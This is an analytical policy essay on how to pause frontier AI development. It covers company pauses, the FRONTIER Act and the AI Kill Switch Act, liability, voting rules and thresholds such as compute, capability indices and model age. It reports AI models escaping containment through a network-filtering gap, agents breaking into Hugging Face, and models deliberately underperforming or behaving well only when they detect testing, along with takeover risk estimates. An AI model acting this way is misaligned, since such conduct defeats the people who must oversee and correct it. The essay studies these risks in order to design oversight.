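
A developer sees trouble first and can act on it fastest, and OpenAI ordered its own stops several times in the second half of 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also adopted a procedure that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), requires monitoring tools to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately.

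The next serious test came on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach an external chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

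OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. It said it would resume only after validating its fixes and testing them further against attack. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

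These decisions show that laboratories sometimes stop themselves, even when doing so costs money and delays products. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September it had paused some training as well, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

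But the September failure was partly one of authority. The broken shutdown was a technical fault, yet someone knew about the alert within minutes, and the August procedure gave staff only half an hour to clear an alarm or stop the run. In November OpenAI announced that it could now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that a job would stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order, which would have mattered far more in September.

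Detection can also fail before anyone has a decision to make. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel's finding that OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The company had the right to stop throughout those two months but no apparent reason to do so.

In each of these cases the company chose the trigger, set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in August, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the result. The people who could refuse a slowdown were therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success. The pauses of 2026 lasted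 only days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a laboratory would hold back for six months while a rival took its customers.

### Moving the right to stop outside the company

As of October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop any of its work. There are five obvious candidates for that role, and each has its own typical way of failing.

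An independent verifier, an outside organisation that assesses whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, is close to the evidence and can act within hours. But it depends on the developer for access and often for its fees. Even if it were incorruptible, nobody elected it to decide whether reducing risk is worth delaying medical research. This is a good reason to let verifiers measure, recommend and perhaps order very short halts, but to leave decisions about longer halts to someone with a public mandate.

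A specialist agency has that mandate indirectly and can build up expertise. It typically fails by not using the powers it has. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An agency can also fall behind because the people able to evaluate a frontier model can earn far more by building one.

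A minister can order a slowdown overnight, and it is clear who is responsible. That makes a minister the easiest decision-maker to authorise, but also the most exposed to politics. A minister may stop a company because it has annoyed the president, or decline to stop one because its share price matters before an election. Lutnick's order in June raised suspicions of the first kind.

Legislators have the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, and they should also decide who holds the other decision rights and on what terms. They are badly suited to ruling on particular models because they cannot follow the technical evidence month by month, and a vote on one named company's product would look more like punishment than regulation.

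Judges are independent of both the company and the minister, so they are well suited to reversing a bad decision but poorly suited to making the first one. Courts can act only when somebody brings a case, and they have no engineers of their own. A company that loses money from a stop order will sue, but people who face a small risk from a model that officials have let through may not know they have grounds to.

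Giving all four rights to any single holder therefore looks unsafe, and the bills now before Congress are best understood as different ways of dividing them.

### The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft

House members introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The first is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors it with five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The second is the AI Kill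 Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

Neither bill is law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed them. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any AI law would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

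The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers assess risk and the commerce secretary decide whether to act on it. The largest developers would have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. If a verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. He must consult an under secretary for AI security, whom he appoints, but does not need that official's agreement.

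The 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a nervous verifier can put off reaching one. The referral is a request that the secretary consider an order, so he can refuse. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier, a private technical contractor, would therefore have to make a political judgement, weighing cures and profits against deaths.

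The bill's rules for lifting an order are more careful than its rules for issuing one. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed. A developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. Under such a rule, Lutnick could not have kept Fable 5 locked down "until further notice". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, these orders would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should stop another department from using export law instead, at least if it gives that risk as its reason.

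The Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order AI systems slowed or shut down, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Orders could range from limits on a model's response rate, compute or users to a complete shutdown. The bill would also require developers to maintain a working ability to slow or shut down their systems. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September suggests this requirement is sensible, since an order is useless if the switch does not work. Defying an emergency shutdown order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

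Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test, so the secretary apparently could not act if the event that the sponsors cite happened again. Because the emergency power concerns deployed models, it would also do little about a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

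The choice of department also matters. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so its secretary may be slow to stop a leading exporter. Homeland Security leans the other way, because its officials answer for attacks but seldom for delayed products.

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third version, a bill that would place a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026) relays these terms from Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge a decision in federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. They had published no text by 14 September.

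### What the laboratories have asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI both want federal rules, but in June they disagreed about the government's power to block a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

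The same blueprint states that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". That is hard to reconcile with leaving every release decision to the developer. OpenAI could answer that publishing the evaluation and the company's response to it would create public pressure, and that CAISI needs time to become competent before it is trusted with more authority. The second point is fair, but a body that can neither block a release nor delay it by finishing an evaluation late has only the right to measure and recommend. Later in the year OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation based on models' capabilities, but it did not make clear whether that should include a power to block releases.

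Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would go further, giving the government legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It proposes penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue and safeguards against misuse of the power. Anthropic published it within weeks of losing two models to an export order, which gave it more reason than most companies to want the safeguards. By November, Amodei had proposed letting testers block internal training as well as release.

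| Right | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's June blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Licensed verifiers at the largest developers. Commerce can demand extra assessments. | Developers, who report incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. | CAISI, plus assessors that it certifies. |
| Recommend | The verifier, which must refer an imminent risk within 72 hours. | The commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, when consulted. | CAISI. |
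| Stop | The commerce secretary alone. | The homeland security secretary. | The developer. |
| Let work resume | The commerce secretary, who must lift the order once its conditions are met. | The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. | The developer. |

Both bills give a single cabinet member the power to order a stop, and other officials can only advise him. This is quick and satisfies the demand for a named decision owner. It also means that developers and the public initially depend on one person's judgement, whether he orders a stop or declines to.

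### Liability instead of a power to stop

Another answer is to give nobody the right to stop a model in advance, and to make developers pay for any harm they cause. The case for this is stronger than supporters of pacing sometimes admit. A developer knows more about its model than any official does, and the prospect of ruinous damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Courts would judge actual harm instead of forecasts. Useful models would reach people without waiting for permission. A president could not use a predicted disaster as a pretext to block the product of a company he disliked, because someone would first have to show an injury.

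Liability is less effective for very large harms and for harms that are hard to trace or reverse. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident, and the outcomes that most worry supporters of pacing are far worse. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once a potential harm is large enough to bankrupt it, making the harm ten times larger does not increase its incentive to be careful. It may also be hard to prove which model helped an anonymous attacker. A lawsuit can take years, and by then the developer will have released several more generations of models. Compensation also cannot remedy an irreversible loss of control.

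The disagreement therefore depends on whether the worst outcomes are likely enough to design for. Somebody who expects AI to cause ordinary accidents, such as failed products and data breaches, can reasonably prefer liability and reject prior restraint, but anyone who sees even a few per cent chance of an unrecoverable disaster cannot rely on liability alone. A regime can have both, and liability would be valuable in the many cases below the threshold for a stop order. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket exemptions from liability. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct. Perhaps few firms would accept the work without this shield, but it also removes one penalty for missing a danger.

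### How many bodies should have to agree

If the right to stop exists, a regime could give it to more than one body. Whether that makes the regime safer or just slower depends on the voting rule. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose three bodies, such as a verifier, an agency and a panel of scientists, review each model separately. Each fails to flag 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

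Suppose three bodies judge each model independently, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can order a stop, only 0.8% of dangerous models get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but 27.1% of safe models are stopped (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If all three must agree, only 0.1% of safe models are stopped, but 48.8% of dangerous models get through, since a single miss is enough to let one through. If two must agree, 10.4% of dangerous models get through and 2.8% of safe models are stopped.

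Whether the two-body rule is the best compromise depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 50 models in every 1,000 are dangerous. Requiring one vote instead of two would then catch about five more dangerous models but cause about 231 more false stops. The change is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is at least 48 times as bad as a false stop. Most people would probably consider a possible catastrophe that much worse than a two-week delay, but they might not if the delay lasted a year.

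All of this assumes that the three bodies err independently. They would probably read much of the same evidence, such as the developer's own test results or one verifier's report. If the tests overlook a dangerous ability, or the model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested, all three will be wrong together. If they always reached the same verdict, every voting rule would give the same 20% and 10%, and two of the three bodies would add nothing. The table also includes a middle case, in which shared evidence leads them to the same verdict half the time and they judge independently otherwise.

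| Votes needed to stop | Misses, independent | False stops, independent | Misses, half shared | False stops, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Two | 10.4% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% |

When judges share half their evidence, the most cautious rule misses 13 times as many dangers as when they share none. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the old legal maxim that one witness is no witness, and add that one AI model checking another counts as a single witness. The same applies to officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier's report would go to the under secretary, who would advise the secretary, so all three could end up endorsing one set of tests. To benefit from having several judges, a regime has to give them separate access to the model and different methods, for instance by having one body run tests while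 another works from incident records.

The arithmetic is also a reason to set different rules for short and long stops. Any one body could halt a model for a week or two, but a second would have to agree before the halt continued. Safe models would then face a brief interruption 27.1% of the time, assuming independent judgement, but a long one only 2.8% of the time. However, 9.6% of dangerous models would be halted by one body and then released because no other body had noticed anything, unless new evidence emerged during the halt. The FRONTIER Act has a similar sequence of provisional and final orders, but the same secretary issues both. He must find better reasons for the final order, but nobody else has to agree with it.

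## Public thresholds: what triggers a slowdown and who may move the line

Whoever has the right to stop a model needs a rule for when to do so, and outsiders need a way to tell whether the decision-maker followed it. A published threshold can meet both needs. It is a stated value of a measurable quantity that triggers a duty or restriction when a company or model crosses it.

Some thresholds determine which companies and models a law covers, while others determine when a covered company has to slow down. Current legislation is much more precise about coverage. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. But the commerce secretary may order a stop because of an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a "present or impending" risk that is also "foreseeable and material". Because the bill quantifies the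 harm but not its probability, two honest officials could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had crossed the line.

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

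*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, gives four reasons for using compute. It roughly tracks capability; developers can estimate it before training; outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets; and it rises with cost, so the burden falls on the companies with the most money. Capability tests cannot provide an estimate before training because they need a model to test.

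There are two ways to count the operations in a training run. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time they run. The other multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six, the standard approximation for operations per parameter per token. By this method, training a model with a trillion parameters takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10^26 on 17 trillion. Only the larger run crosses the American threshold, though nobody would expect one model to be much more dangerous than the other. A developer close to the threshold can stay under it by ending training slightly early.

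Developers can also get capability from compute that the rule doesn't count. The law firm Cravath (2026) gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and can obtain powerful capabilities with a fraction of the operations. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the compute that a different company used for the model being copied. Erben and colleagues add that some of newer models' ability comes from longer reasoning while answering, which happens after training. They would count all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters, unless a stated exclusion applies.

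They conclude that regulators should use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and should not expect it to track a fixed level of capability. That role seems right, because compute works as a first filter that takes little effort to apply and leaves officials little discretion once the counting rules are settled. But it would be a poor reason to order a stop, since a very large model may be harmless.

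### The size of the developer

The FRONTIER Act also sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it complies. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and must also retain a licensed verifier.

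Financial figures are harder to dispute than test results, and the bill counts spending however a company books it. But companies still manipulate measures of size. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, cite evidence that firms underreport their workforces to avoid legal obligations. Their own paper is a theoretical study of rules that reward people for a score they can falsify at some cost. Rules designed as if no one would falsify the score lead to falsification and misallocate resources. A size threshold should therefore avoid attaching too much to a single line. If a company needs a verifier when it spends $10 billion but not when it spends $9.9 billion, it has a strong reason to reclassify $100 million. Phasing the duties in as spending rises would weaken that reason.

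The bill has a larger gap, because a developer must meet both tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would not even count as large. It would be exempt from the framework, the audit and the verifier, although a company that devotes all its compute to research is a more obvious candidate for recursive self-improvement than one that uses much of it to serve customers. Congress could close the gap by requiring either test instead of both, and the bill would still cover only developers that had trained a model above the compute line. Exempting smaller companies is reasonable in itself, and it affects whether thresholds become a barrier to the largest laboratories' rivals.

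### Capability scores and speed limits

A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely because it depends on what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the work of setting these thresholds to developers. Each large developer's framework must identify the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer must publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to the framework. The under secretary for AI security writes minimum requirements for these frameworks and reviews them at least once a year.

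Verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence, and can lose the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. This should help keep the tests current. But two verifiers could hold companies to different standards, and companies would then prefer the more lenient one. How lenient a verifier could be would depend largely on how strict the government made its minimum requirements for assessments.

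A shared index would avoid that problem. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ideally, the shared index would add some private tests and focus on risky abilities such as automating AI research.

An index also makes it possible to write a speed limit as a number. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a law allowed only 10 points a year. A gain of 14 points, which takes one year at the recent trend, would then take 1.4 years (14 ÷ 10), or nearly five months longer. The effect depends on how fast developers would otherwise have gone:

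| Underlying trend, points a year | Time to gain 14 points, no cap | Time with a 10-point cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.75 years | 1.75 years |
| 14 | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 28 | 6 months | 1.4 years |

The cap costs nothing if progress slows down, and adds almost eleven months if it doubles in speed.

The rule must specify whose progress it limits. If it applied to the industry's best score, the first company to release a better model could use up the whole year's allowance, so every developer would rush to release first. A published ceiling that rises by 10 points a year and applies to every developer's models, including those in internal use, would be better. Rivals could then catch up with the leader without exceeding the ceiling. Progress would still come in jumps, and a model 5 points better than its predecessor would use half the annual allowance. Unless companies became good at forecasting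 their results, the ceiling would mostly restrict the use of finished models, because a developer would learn a model's score only after paying to train it.

Saturation is a more serious problem, because a test that models answer almost perfectly can no longer separate a good model from a better one. On a test of 100 questions, the score of a model that is right 97% of the time has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a difference between 97 and 99 may be luck. If most tests in an index were saturated, measured progress would flatten and the speed limit would stop binding just when models were at their strongest. Harder tests would fix this, but someone has to decide how to convert the new scores to the old scale, and a change in that conversion could push a company over the ceiling without any change in its model. Whoever can revise the index can therefore move the line, so revising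 the index should require the same procedure as moving the line.

Developers normally want high test scores, but a ceiling would give them a reason to want low ones. The AI Futures Project expects that some might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research. It thinks assessors could probably catch this by fine-tuning a model on the tested tasks to reveal its real ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of training models to underperform. Marketing provides another check, because a company will struggle to advertise a model as the best available while reporting a mediocre score to the regulator, but this doesn't work for models used only inside the company.

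Measurements made in good faith can differ, as the Institute for Progress found with Anthropic's and Epoch AI's in August. A developer might have exceeded a speed limit on one measure but not the other, so the law would need to specify in advance which index it uses.

### Shares of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes introducing four measures, roughly in order of difficulty. The government could begin with a temporary pause, then let development resume under either minimum shares of compute for approved purposes or a minimum age for models that assist AI research. A limit on assessed risk would come last because it needs the most preparation.

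Under the compute-share rule, a company might have to use 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for transparent safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the rule would make companies publish the code and results of everything in the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors. However, too much transparency would discourage companies from using their real production code in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The proposal therefore starts with a minimum of about 5% for transparent safety research, so that little is lost if companies misuse it, and raises the minimum once the arrangement works.

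Leicht's objection that input limits are easy to game applies here. To stop a developer from having an outside firm generate its training data, the AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. But during a full pause, companies might still generate training data for later use, and people could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

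Some evidence also suggests that limiting compute would slow research less than its supporters hope. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation much. But he also found that the compute requirements of the more resource-intensive improvements were doubling every year, so a cap might have more effect in future.

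*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a November update from the AI Futures Project, describes how an outsider could check the share of compute a company devotes to each purpose. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. The example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to build something more durable.

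Classifying the work leaves room for discretion. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit they cannot give a precise definition. Companies would argue over thousands of borderline jobs, and an auditor who favored one company might be hard to catch.

A fixed share also constrains a company less as its total compute grows. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of compute reduces it to less than a quarter of its former size. But a company that doubled its total compute every year would regain its original capabilities compute in just over two years without breaking the rule. To keep that amount down for longer, the regulator would have to keep lowering the share.

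### The age of models used for research

An age rule restricts which models may help with AI research, without limiting compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this work. Amodei recommends a shorter period of 60 to 90 days, which would apply only to models "with significantly greater capabilities" and which a qualified agency could extend substantially at its discretion. Anthropic's own 14-day period begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt.

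Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Amodei's recommended period of 60 to 90 days would give 360 to 540 days, and a nine-month rule about four and a half years. These are upper limits, because researchers would keep working with older models during the waits. Häggström himself calls his assumption of no progress in that time optimistic. He is right that 14 days is very little. The Straits Times reports that Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

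Outsiders can check a date easily, but checking how a company uses a model requires auditors to read its activity logs and decide what counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. The project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

Developers could manipulate the clock. They keep fine-tuning models after the main training run, so a developer could declare a model finished and go on improving it during the waiting period. It could also introduce a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates already make it hard to tell new models from modified ones. A regulator could restart the clock whenever an update raised a model's score by a stated number of points, but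 the age rule would then have the same weaknesses as the index.

In exchange, an age rule slows development at a more useful time. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. An age rule allows faster progress then and slower progress later, when the group thinks a delay is worth more. It also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

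### Assessed risk

The remaining AI Futures measure would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would then combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The illustrative limit is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month.

That limit follows from the project's estimate that a well-run regime would still leave about a 40% chance of an AI takeover. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the cumulative risk would reach 40% after 17 months (1 − 0.99^51). The project concedes that this risk is enormously high, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Spread over the hours in a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times that rate, and an AI takeover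 would be far worse than a plane crash.

Unlike a compute rule, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its developer. But nobody can measure a monthly risk of existential catastrophe by counting past cases. One assessor could put the risk below the limit, at 0.5%, and another above it, at 2%, and no later event short of the catastrophe would show whose estimate was closer.

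The AI Futures Project thinks a hostile government could abuse a risk limit more easily than a compute rule, which binds all frontier companies alike. A company might still bribe officials to ignore a breach of a compute rule, but such corruption is easier to expose because the company either exceeded its share or didn't. Under a risk limit, the result depends on an assessor's judgement, and nobody can prove that the judgement was biased.

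The argument is persuasive about enforcement but less so about the choice of rule. A requirement to use 70% of compute to serve customers would barely affect a company that already did so, while Larsen and Dean's example company, at 19%, would have to find many more customers or leave chips idle. Leicht mentions that Mark Zuckerberg suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to serving users, and that cynics might think this suits Meta's strengths. A government could choose a percentage to hurt a particular company, but it would at least have to do so publicly, and the rule would also bind the companies it favored.

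### Time to build and time to check

Another possible trigger comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues' question about AI that produces new AI too quickly for people to check. Developers could publish how long their latest model took to build, and verifiers could publish how long an adequate review of it took. The developer would have to slow down if building took less time than review. For example, if a company produced a new model every 60 days and each review took 90, reviewers working on one model at a time would fall another 30 days behind with every release.

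This trigger measures the ability to oversee AI more directly than the others, and it requires no agreement about how dangerous a model is. It would also expose weaknesses in existing proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, which requires verifiers to report only every six months. Leicht asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. The obvious way to cheat is to shorten the review, perhaps by letting the developer's own AI do most of it, so someone independent would have to define what an adequate review includes.

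| Trigger | Who measures it | Main way round it | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with checks by cloud providers | Copying a stronger model's outputs, or stopping just short | Little |
| Developer size | Accountants | Having almost no revenue | Very little |
| Capability score | Independent testers | Deliberate underperformance | Some, in choosing and revising tests |
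| Shares of compute | The developer, with an auditor checking its logs | Relabelling research, or buying more chips | Moderate, in classifying work |
| Age of research models | Auditors reading activity logs | Training a "finished" model further | Moderate, in deciding what counts as research |
| Assessed risk | Outside assessors | Pressure on the assessors | A great deal |
| Time to build and check | The developer and its verifier | Shortening the review | Moderate, in defining an adequate review |

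### Who may move the line

Any fixed threshold will go out of date, so the power to change it matters almost as much as its initial value. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the under secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision and its basis. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

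Better algorithms push in the opposite direction, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models released up to 2023 that the requirement halved about every eight months, or slightly less than threefold a year. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, far below the American line. The estimate's range of uncertainty was wide, and the rate may have changed since. At twofold a year the figure would be 2.5 × 10^25, and at fivefold 4 × 10^24. The capability falls outside the bill at all three rates, and only Congress, not the under secretary, could bring it back.

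A line that only rises makes sense if the aim is to pace the frontier, since yesterday's capabilities should then drop out of the regime as the leaders move on to larger models. It also protects universities and small companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach. But the bill tells the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. A model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when it gets cheaper to train. Defenders may have used the two years to prepare, which would justify a higher line in some cases, but the under secretary should be able to reach either conclusion.

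The EU has more flexibility. The Commission can raise or lower its thresholds, and add benchmarks and indicators, through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers granted by the AI Act. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block these acts. The 10^25 threshold would also cover models with a given capability for longer. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls threefold each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations stays above the threshold for about 25 months.

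The European Commission's *Article 51* also allows the Commission to designate an individual model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used, which the cost of training can indicate. The recital behind this power, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's types of input and output, and its level of autonomy.

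This would let the Commission cover a distilled model that the compute count misses. It would also let officials single out one company, which the AI Futures Project fears could happen with risk assessments. The danger is smaller here because the criteria are public, developers can challenge the decision, and designation brings safety duties rather than an order to stop.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator can only loosen the thresholds, whereas Amodei's description of his waiting period gives the agency discretion only to tighten it. The first restriction guards against creeping regulation and the second against lobbying for exemptions. Neither suits a technology whose future speed is so uncertain. A regime could instead let the regulator move a threshold in either direction within limits that legislators set, such as a factor of three in any year, after publishing its calculation and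 hearing objections. If a sudden advance made the ordinary procedure too slow, the regulator could make a temporary change first and justify it afterwards.

### Automatic triggers and triggers that open a decision

Crossing a threshold can trigger a restriction automatically or require someone to decide whether to impose one. An automatic trigger is fast, treats companies alike, and works even when officials are reluctant to confront a powerful firm. But it takes no account of context, so a mistake in the index could halt a harmless model, and a developer that stayed just below the line would face no restriction however dangerous its model was.

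The FRONTIER Act uses both automatic and discretionary triggers. A developer takes on its duties as soon as it passes the size thresholds, but the secretary "may" issue a stop order and isn't required to. The EU takes a middle course by presuming that a model exceeding 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities unless its developer can show otherwise.

Whether a slowdown starts automatically or requires a decision should depend on how reliable the measurement is and how much harm a mistake would do. A capability score can automatically trigger a waiting period of a few weeks, because an unnecessary one does little harm. A score alone should not trigger a halt of several months, and a risk estimate that one assessor put at 0.5% and another at 2% is an even weaker basis for one. The two approaches could also work in sequence. For example, crossing the threshold would automatically bar a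 model from AI research for 14 days, and within that time the decision-maker would have to extend the restriction or end it.

The regime also needs a rule for what happens if the decision-maker doesn't act by the deadline. If the restriction lapses, an understaffed or timid agency will let dangerous models through by default. If it continues, the agency can stop a company indefinitely without giving a reason. It seems better to let the restriction lapse after a short automatic hold, provided the agency has to announce publicly that it let the deadline pass.

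An official also needs the power to act on a dangerous model that has crossed no threshold, because every trigger in the table can be circumvented. This power should be harder to use than the automatic triggers. The official would have to explain why the thresholds missed the danger, and propose a change to them if the same thing could happen again.

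## Public reasons and secret evidence

Anyone who orders a company to hold back a model should have to explain why, because people outside government can judge the decision only if they know the reasons for it. But the explanation may be dangerous. An official who holds back a model because it can break into power stations may be unable to prove this without describing how. The official may also have to reveal the test, and a developer could then train its next model to get around it.

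This conflict affects only part of the material. A decision about a model produces several kinds of information, most of which would be of little use to an attacker.

| Material | Harm from publishing it | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
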